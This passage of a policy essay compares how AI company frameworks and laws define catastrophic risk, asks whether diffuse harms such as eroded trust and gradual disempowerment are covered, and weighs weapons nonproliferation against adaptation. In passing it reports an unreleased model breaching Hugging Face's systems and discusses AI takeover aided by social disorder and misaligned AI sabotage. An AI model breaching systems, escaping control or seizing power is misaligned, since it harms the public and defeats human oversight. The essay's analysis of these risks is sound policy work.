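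The timing looks suspicious but proves little about OpenAI's motives, because the same revision also abolished the "low" and "medium" levels and took nuclear and radiological weapons off the tracked list. Fortune reports that experts were divided, and that some praised the clearer categories. It is harder to explain why OpenAI didn't move persuasion to its new "research categories", which cover capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there, although it says it can't fully study them without classified information. Persuasion seems to fit the description at least as well.

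Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition applied its research on how generative AI manipulates people. It considered manipulation a relatively slow threat that society's existing defences could help to contain. Both companies thought much of the response had to come from society, but OpenAI took this as a reason to leave persuasion out, while Google DeepMind took it as a reason for milder precautions.

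The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code includes manipulation because of the danger to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

Harmful manipulation therefore reappeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets the new laws. The document describes three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing before it. That may well be true of influence operations, which depend on what users do. But without tiers, outsiders can't tell how manipulative a model would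 have to be before OpenAI held it back.

All these definitions also concern deliberate manipulation, or at least a model that strategically distorts people's behaviour, but trust can decline without either. Voters may stop believing genuine recordings because fakes exist, or a town may lose its only newspaper because readers prefer automatic summaries. The lists again include persuasion, but in the form that most resembles a specific risk, and they still omit the more diffuse part of the problem.

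OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, may do more about diffuse harms. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company has reorganised them around five values. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version.

### Anthropic's broad definition and short list

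Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company rewrote in February and last revised in July, defines catastrophic risk more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm. It gives no number of deaths and includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse would clearly count. The policy then sets four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
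- AI that lets a well-resourced team develop new ones, with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in important fields, including AI itself.

The last threshold comes closest to covering a diffuse harm, because Anthropic's reasons for it include rapid disruption of the global balance of power. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry include controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from using internal models to cause a catastrophe. Those controls would make a sudden seizure of power harder, but they wouldn't stop a company from gaining political influence over twenty years by lawfully earning a growing share of the economy's profits.

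For other harms, Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations shows that researchers can measure some of these harms. If the share of conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs doubled next year, Anthropic might well respond, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold that would require it to. The policy does call for specified protections if a model crosses its threshold for biological weapons.

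Anthropic's risk reports, which assess how dangerous its models are now, have the same focus. One concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the August edition as covering autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. He finds it odd that the core threat models omit cyberattacks, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own.

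Anthropic also omits cyberattacks, a well-understood specific risk, which suggests that it excludes any harm that seems too small by itself, whether diffuse or specific. This rule affects diffuse harms more, because the case for taking them seriously rests on their combined effects. Lost jobs, weak newspapers and distrust of officials could each be too small to qualify, yet together disable a government's response to a pandemic.

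Incidents also draw companies' attention to specific risks. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI announced its rewrite after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A slow harm gives a company no comparable occasion to revise its estimates, even if the company takes that harm seriously.

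Anthropic's requests to governments reflect the same priorities. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), calls for investment in society's resilience to make biological or cyber attacks harder to carry out. Some of that spending would presumably help in other emergencies too, but the proposal is designed around attacks.

### What counts as a catastrophe in law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) counts much smaller harms as catastrophic than OpenAI does, but it is stricter about how they must occur. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a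 serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, an AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe. The fraud imagined earlier, which took 150 billion dollars through millions of separate thefts, would not count as one, even though the loss is 150 times the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of damage, and didn't require a single incident. But the harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from an AI system acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Amendments negotiated by the governor then moved the law much closer to California's. The original wording shows that deleting "single incident" from these laws would not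 be enough to cover lost work or eroded trust, because the laws also limit how the harm can be caused, which excludes most diffuse harms.

Legislators had practical reasons to write the laws this way. A developer can report a single incident, and a regulator can investigate it. If a developer had to report every contribution to public distrust, it couldn't know when it had complied.

The laws cover "loss of control", but the phrase means something different from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. OpenAI's legal framework defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In gradual disempowerment, people in general lose their influence even though every model may obey its operator. Stix and colleagues note that the EU Code's definition doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A country could therefore permanently hand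 its courts and treasury to obedient AI systems without a loss of control in the legal sense, even though one system's temporary escape could count as one.

The EU AI Act can cover diffuse harm much more easily. Its definition of "systemic risk" includes foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely and are specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or a single incident. The Code of Practice names four risks and gives examples of others that developers should consider, including risks to economic security and democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. Developers have to judge whether their own models pose any of these other risks at a systemic level. OpenAI's framework currently addresses only the four named risks.

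| Rules | Size of harm | Must it be a single incident? | Can a slow harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes, if it can't be remedied and meets the other criteria |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, with no figure | No | Under the definition, but no threshold covers social decline |
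| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over 1 billion dollars | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | No | Yes, if it is specific to the most capable models |

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that even the EU's definition is too narrow. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold doesn't measure how widely a model is used, so it could exclude a small model that every court in a country relied on and include a huge one that few people used. They point out that financial regulators, who developed the idea of systemic risk, look at how institutions affect one another, which tells them much more than a property of any single institution.

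Hacker and colleagues think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, does better. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the spread of illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, minors and public well-being. For eroded trust, the number of users is surely a better guide than computing power, because a mediocre system that half a country consults every day can mislead more people than an advanced one with few users. But the Act has no core definition of systemic risk, and critics cited by Hacker and colleagues fear that this leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms.

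Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections through which failures spread. They also distinguish among failures of one widely used model, correlated failures of several models, and failures that arise when AI becomes part of platforms or public institutions. If judges all came to rely on machine-written drafts, that would be an example of the last kind. The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses cover some AI that assists judges, but they apply to each system individually, so every system could comply while judges collectively lost the habit of checking the drafts.

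### Who is responsible for what developers can't test?

The best defence of narrow lists is that developers can test for the harms on them. A developer can compare volunteers who use a model with volunteers who don't, but it can't measure the model's effect on a whole country this way, because there is no identical country without the model. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A rule that drastic needs a trigger that people can check. If the trigger were a fall in public trust, the company could always blame the fall on something else.

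Making developers responsible for keeping trust in government above some level might also be dangerous, because it would give them a reason to make their models defend the government. Citizens have good reason to distrust some institutions, and few would want an AI company to decide which ones.

A company acting alone would often achieve little anyway. Suppose five equally large companies have together reduced trust by 5 percentage points, and one withdraws its model. If nine-tenths of its users move to similar models, trust recovers by only 0.1 points. Anthropic reasons similarly about catastrophic risks. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace of development. But this is a reason to make rules for all developers, and someone would still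 have to decide which harms those rules cover.

Critics can reply that if developers leave out whatever they can't test, nobody takes responsibility for it, and persuasion is an example. OpenAI said that much of the problem needed a solution from society, but California's legislators then wrote a law about single incidents, and the EU relied on developers to identify further risks in their own models.

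Diffuse harms do have regulators, so the complaint goes too far if it means they have none. Labour ministries dealt with unemployment, competition authorities with concentrated markets, and electoral commissions with campaigns long before AI, and they still do. But they mostly lack responsibility for the interactions between these harms, which Bales considers the most dangerous part. Hacker and colleagues recommend closer coordination between regulators and explicit attention to collective harms.

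The International AI Safety Report, which experts wrote for an international group of governments, isn't limited to what one company can test. Its 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under systemic risks, it discusses effects on the labour market and on human autonomy in detail. It cites a study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours without AI after working with it for several months. The 2025 edition had a broader scope and also listed market concentration, environmental damage and privacy among the systemic risks. The 2026 edition sets no threshold at which a government should act on any systemic risk.

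Governments could begin with what researchers can already measure after a model's release. A law could require every large developer to publish yearly figures like those of Sharma and colleagues, using a common method so that outsiders could compare companies. If the share of conversations with severe disempowering potential doubled across the industry, a regulator would have to investigate and publish its conclusions. This response is much weaker than halting development, and it would miss harms that don't appear in conversations, such as a newspaper closing. But nobody would have to prove beforehand that the trend would end in catastrophe.

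## Would stopping the spread of weapons cover the gap?

Companies and lawmakers could defend their short lists of risks without relying on what developers can test. If a slow decline can cause mass death only through weapons, war or disease, then a government that blocks those three routes has prevented the worst outcomes, whatever weakened society beforehand. It wouldn't need to set a threshold for lost trust or explain how lost trust leads to catastrophe.

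Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* comes close to this view. It covers catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI rather than from an AI takeover. One of its categories, "decay", includes failing infrastructure, unrest over job losses and the erosion of shared truth. Martin considers decay highly plausible, but because it lacks an identifiable failure mode, sees "no obvious path to existential catastrophe" in it except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

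### The case for blocking the means

Unemployment and distrust kill people, through poverty, suicide and refused vaccines. But to kill hundreds of millions within a few years, they would almost certainly have to lead to something else, such as an epidemic, a nuclear war or a famine. Many different declines might therefore lead to mass death through the same few kinds of event. This is the best argument for concentrating on weapons, because a government could guard against those events without knowing which decline was coming.

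*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, supports the argument by working backward from extinction. Its researchers asked how AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate overheating of the climate. They couldn't rule extinction out, but found it immensely hard to bring about because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. An AI system would need to have extinction as its goal, control key physical systems, win people's help or hide its plans, and keep running with nobody left to maintain it. Few paths meet all those conditions, and guarding dangerous materials and machinery would block some of them.

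Bostrom (2019) gives the philosophical version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none has yet been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are grey because they require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them from household items. Even if nearly everyone had refused, a few people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for ransom.

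Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

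The risk of a disaster depends heavily on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose that each person with the ability has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of using it. If 10 million people have the ability, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 63 percent. If only 1 million have it, the chance is 9.5 percent, and with 100,000 it is 1 percent. A government can reduce the risk this way by keeping the ability rare, without changing anyone's motives.

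In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base policy proposals on this reasoning. They warn that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to track the most advanced AI chips, companies to protect trained models from theft, and developers to build safeguards into the models, much as states limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They combine these measures with deterrence between states and efforts to stay competitive, so they don't present nonproliferation as sufficient.

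### Is the exception really the only one?

Martin gives each scenario two scores out of 10. One is for how plausible the scenario is. The other, severity, is for how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it happened. The scores for decay seem at first to make the case for weapons:

| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable AI used everywhere with little oversight | 7 | 2 |
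| An AI company too powerful for anyone to challenge | 6 | 3 |
| Cascading failure of automated infrastructure | 4 | 4 |
| Mass addiction to virtual worlds | 3 | 4 |
| AI-spread ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| Weapons of mass harm within reach of small groups | 5 | 8 |

Martin says these scores come from intuition and are meant only to suggest where to look harder. They don't quite support the claim that weapons are the only exception. Martin rates the spread of cruel ideologies, which requires no weapons, as just as severe as the spread of weapons, though much less plausible.

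A larger problem is that the conclusion follows partly from how Martin defines decay. The category covers only scenarios that don't clearly lock in a disastrous state or kill most of humanity, so few routes to existential catastrophe could fall under it. Martin puts routes that end in a permanent social order under "totalitarianism" instead. In one of these, AI takes over most work, wealth passes down within a small elite, and some states commit atrocities with automated police and soldiers. This diffuse harm begins with lost jobs and doesn't depend on the spread of weapons.

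Blocking the known routes to catastrophe also works less well if other routes are unknown. Martin drew on a survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett that let respondents assign probability to scenarios outside the five listed, and the median they assigned was 20 percent. Some respondents described fragile automated infrastructure or a gradual erosion of values and institutions, and a treaty on pathogens would not address either.

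### Six endings

A fairer test of the argument is to ask what would change in each proposed ending if governments kept weapons from spreading. "Weapons" here includes software that can do mass harm, such as an AI system that attacks power grids.

| Ending | Effect of denying weapons | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Prevents many attacks, delays others | Insiders, state programmes, laboratory leaks |
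| Nuclear war between weakened states | Limits how many states could fight one | War between states that already have the weapons |
| Infrastructure collapse | Prevents or delays some attacks | Accidents and failures that spread by themselves |
| Permanent authoritarian rule | Mostly leaves it untouched | Rulers who lawfully command the weapons |
| Gradual disempowerment | Leaves it untouched | The whole process |
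| AI takeover made easier by disorder | Delays it | AI systems that people have already put in charge of weapons |

The argument is strongest for an engineered pandemic. Chin maps the pathway from a biological design tool to a release. Developers can limit what the tool is able to do, and health services can make an outbreak less likely to become a pandemic. But restricting access can't prevent every release. In the American anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others, investigators concluded that the culprit had expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. Keeping that knowledge and equipment from outsiders wouldn't have stopped him. Bales adds that dangerous agents have leaked by accident even from very secure facilities.

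Nuclear war between states is a different problem, because the states most likely to fight one already have the weapons. Stopping more states from getting them is worthwhile, since nine nuclear states make 36 possible pairs of opponents and twelve would make 66, but it does nothing about the existing 36 pairs. Bostrom also considers Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concern that new technology could give even defensive states a reason to strike first. The remedies would be arms control, reliable communication and forces that can survive a first strike, all of which depend on relations between rivals rather than on who can get a weapon.

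Martin's infrastructure scenario does begin with a weapon. Hackers working for a rogue state release a self-modifying virus against a rival's financial system, and it spreads worldwide because so many services rely on the same software and chips. Martin compares the result to a major non-nuclear war, with millions of deaths possible but extinction very unlikely. Keeping the virus from the hackers would prevent that attack, but it wouldn't remove the shared flaw, which something else might trigger. The "flash crash" of May 2010 involved no weapon. One large sell order set off a rush of automated trading, and American share prices lost almost a trillion dollars, then recovered within half an hour.

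The argument works poorly for permanent authoritarian rule, because nonproliferation is designed to leave weapons with governments. Chin cites Chile's 1973 coup, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected president and began a 17-year dictatorship. The generals used weapons the state had issued to them. A future government that could replace its soldiers with machines would need no one's permission to own them, and rules against smuggling or theft wouldn't apply.

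The row on gradual disempowerment is the most informative, because two of the main advocates of controlling dangerous technology describe something like it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an "erosion of control", in which people hand over one decision after another to AI until they can't easily take them back. Bostrom's typology includes a vulnerability in which a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total devastates civilisation. He illustrates it with a much worse version of global warming. No one involved has the power to destroy anything, so there is no one to disarm. Bostrom contrasts this with easily made weapons, where the danger comes from a tiny minority with very unusual motives. Police might find that minority, but they can't arrest everyone who uses a cheaper, machine-run service.

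An AI takeover falls in between. Bales argues that disorder would reduce how capable an AI system had to be to seize control and, by making an attempt less risky, how strongly it had to want power. Keeping weapons away from the system would raise both requirements. But he expects that hacking could make this difficult, and that by then people may have handed AI systems most of the power in society. For example, a defence ministry might already have put a system in charge of its drones, so the system wouldn't need to steal them.

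In a note, Bales adds two further routes to catastrophe. Nonproliferation directly addresses the first, in which AI develops new weapons that could be deadlier than nuclear ones or easier to make. It only partly addresses the second, in which a weakened society is vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war, because a natural virus could cause the pandemic and an existing nuclear power could start the war. Of the three outcomes in Bales's main text, nonproliferation would hinder AI takeover but do little about concentrated power or the systemic loss of control.

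Good controls on the spread of weapons would cover more of the gap if catastrophes are measured by deaths. Most of the worst outcomes by that measure come about through a weapon, a war or a disease, and the controls would stop a fair share of them. They would do very little to prevent futures in which nearly everyone survives but humanity permanently loses its potential, which some definitions of catastrophe include.

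### Controls need the institutions that decline damages

Even for preventing mass death, weapons controls work only if inspectors, customs officers, police and laboratory managers do their jobs. Diffuse harms could make all of them less effective, and could also increase the number of people who want to use a weapon. Martin points out that terrorist groups have struggled to recruit people with advanced technical skills and keep them committed to mass killing. Highly persuasive AI could help these groups do both, in which case AI persuasion would be a weapons problem as well as a problem for public debate.

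This could undo a successful policy. In the earlier example, 1 million capable people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of attacking in a given year, produced an annual risk of 9.5 percent. If alienation and recruitment triple each person's chance of attacking, the risk rises to 26 percent, even though the controls work as well as before. If demoralised officials also let the number of capable people double, the risk rises to 45 percent. To get back to 9.5 percent without lowering anyone's chance of attacking, the government would have to cut the number of capable people from 2 million to about 330,000.

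The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested this. It left nuclear weapons in four countries, and the people who guarded the nuclear material could no longer count on being paid. Police in several countries later seized small amounts of stolen uranium and plutonium. The wide spread of weapons that many feared did not happen, partly because the United States paid to secure and dismantle them, and because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads on their territory. The case supports the worry that political collapse endangers weapons controls, but it also shows that stronger states can help secure the weapons. If AI weakened institutions in most rich countries at once, fewer governments would be able to do what the United States did.

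Weapons can also contribute to diffuse harm. Bales suggests that drone attacks on shipping could disrupt trade, cyberattacks could damage infrastructure, and terrorism could make groups within a society suspicious of one another. Counting only the deaths that nonproliferation prevents therefore undervalues it, just as ignoring weapons undervalues work on institutions.

### How well do the controls work now?

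Nuclear controls have the best record. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one, although the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get them. The difficulty of getting fissile material explains much of the rest, since it is scarce and making it takes large plants that are hard to hide. An AI adviser can't supply that material, even though it can explain things to people.

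Biology is harder to police because organisms reproduce and much of the equipment for working with them has ordinary medical uses. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Bostrom recommends background checks in some laboratories, and he wants a few closely monitored companies to make synthetic DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. He describes such measures as partial protection.

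AI models are harder still to contain, because copying one costs almost nothing. A company can monitor a model that runs on its own computers and refuse service to suspicious customers. It can't do either with an open model, which anyone can download and alter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the leading ones. That is only a rough guide to how soon dangerous abilities would spread, because the lag may be different in biology and a developer can try to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model. But restrictions that apply only to the leading companies seem to delay that spread by months rather than years.

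Whether those months matter depends on how much the models help. Chin cites two conflicting assessments. One found no good evidence that publicly available language models significantly increase biological risk, and the other found that recent models could give motivated people significant guidance.

A randomised trial published in 2026 by Hong and co-authors provides better evidence than either, because it measured what people managed to do. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that stood in for part of the work of making a virus. Half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Four people (5.2 percent) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

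The trial is reassuring about the models and users it tested. Good advice wasn't enough to get most beginners through the practical work, which suggests that a lack of hands-on lab skill remains a barrier. But so few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13 percent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect it about seven times out of ten. Participants with AI also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though the differences could be due to chance. The models are now more than a year old, and the trial didn't test whether AI helps trained scientists, which Anthropic's policy treats as a separate danger with its own threshold.

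*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, questions whether the danger is growing at all. Many people in technology claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers, but the post's author had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. It is fair to ask for that data, and the trial by Hong and co-authors doesn't supply it. Its absence isn't decisive, though, because an attack that killed millions would be a break from the past, and a series of much smaller attacks might give no sign of it. Martin, who takes the danger seriously, also doubts the extreme version. Martin's study finds several paths to destructive abilities that could spread widely, but none that could do damage on a global scale without running into shortages of materials.

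If the sceptics are right, nonproliferation prevents less harm than its supporters think. One of the main ways diffuse decline could kill very large numbers of people would also disappear, though its other harms would be unchanged. This would weaken the case for treating both the spread of weapons and diffuse decline as catastrophic.

### What would complete control cost?

Partial controls leave some risk, and Bostrom describes what complete controls would require. If a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials, a civilisation could generally protect itself only by constantly watching everyone, everywhere, and in some cases the surveillance system would have to exist before the discovery. He doesn't recommend building such a system now, but he argues that people who object to surveillance would probably accept much more of it if it were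 the only way to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

But such a system would make permanent authoritarian rule much easier. Martin imagines an alliance of democracies that forms in 2035 to prevent the misuse of AI. Terrorist threats are real, and each new power seems justified. The alliance's tools for countering propaganda begin to distort its own decisions, and temporary surveillance becomes permanent. Martin rates totalitarian outcomes as less plausible than war or decay, but notes that protecting people from terrorists and protecting them from an overgrown security state can require opposite policies.

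Surveillance might also make some people want to attack who otherwise wouldn't, if they came to see the state as an oppressor. In the invented figures, if surveillance halved the number of people capable of an attack but doubled each one's chance of attacking, the risk would stay the same and everyone would be living under surveillance.

The reply to Bostrom on Hanson's blog applies the legal maxim that extreme cases make bad law. A society that designs its institutions around the most frightening technology anyone can imagine may accept large and certain losses to avoid a disaster that never becomes possible. This is a good reason not to build general surveillance in advance, but a much weaker reason to reject narrow measures, such as monitoring companies that make synthetic DNA, which place little burden on anyone outside the industry.

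### Adapting instead

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, rejects nonproliferation as the main response to AI misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that after one company reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. To keep the ability rare, governments would have to control more and more computers and people, until the controls became intrusive and hopeless. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and proposes that governments use it to prepare society, for example by securing software or improving the detection of outbreaks.

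Her argument is strongest for cyberattacks. The same AI that finds a flaw in a program can help the program's owners repair it, and they can send the repair to millions of computers within days. A few months' head start could help defenders considerably, provided hospitals and power companies install the repairs.

Defenders of nonproliferation can reply that defenses against biological threats take much longer to build. If the buffer is about four months, as Epoch's estimate suggests, it is too short to build vaccine factories or refit the ventilation of schools and offices. A government would have to start years before the ability appeared, or lengthen the buffer, most obviously by restricting models, chips and DNA orders. On this view, even temporary controls can be worthwhile, because each month they add makes Toner's own proposal more practical.

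Another reply is that some attacks may favour the attacker however long people have to prepare. Bostrom suspects that technology may never be able to protect against nuclear weapons, and the world has relied on keeping them scarce and deterring their use. If an AI-designed pathogen were as hard to defend against, adaptation would reduce deaths but might not prevent a catastrophe. Martin is more hopeful about defence in general, because governments have far more resources than terrorists and could invest in detection, emergency services and shelters. Nobody knows yet whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the answer could differ between computer viruses and biological ones.

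The two approaches can therefore cover different risks. Controls make most sense where preparation takes years and one successful attack could kill millions, and adaptation where defenders can move quickly or where an ability will spread whatever governments do. Both cost money, but they rarely interfere with each other, as screening DNA orders doesn't stop a city from improving its hospitals.

Adaptation also helps with some problems that nonproliferation doesn't address. Spare hospital capacity helps against a natural pandemic as well as an engineered one, and backup systems keep water running in a blackout, whether a hacker or a faulty update caused it. But like nonproliferation, Toner's examples address attacks and breakdowns. They wouldn't restore the bargaining power of workers replaced by machines, or stop a lawful government from ruling through automated police. Addressing those problems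 would require changes in ownership, law and the command of armed forces.

Adaptation needs public trust even more than weapons controls do. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90 percent of deaths among those who take it. If 80 percent of people accept it, it prevents 72 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur, assuming it doesn't slow the spread of the disease. If years of disinformation have reduced acceptance to 50 percent, the same vaccine prevents only 45 percent. In an outbreak that would have killed 10 million people, the lower acceptance means 2.7 million more deaths, which neither better laboratory security nor faster vaccine production could prevent once the outbreak had begun.
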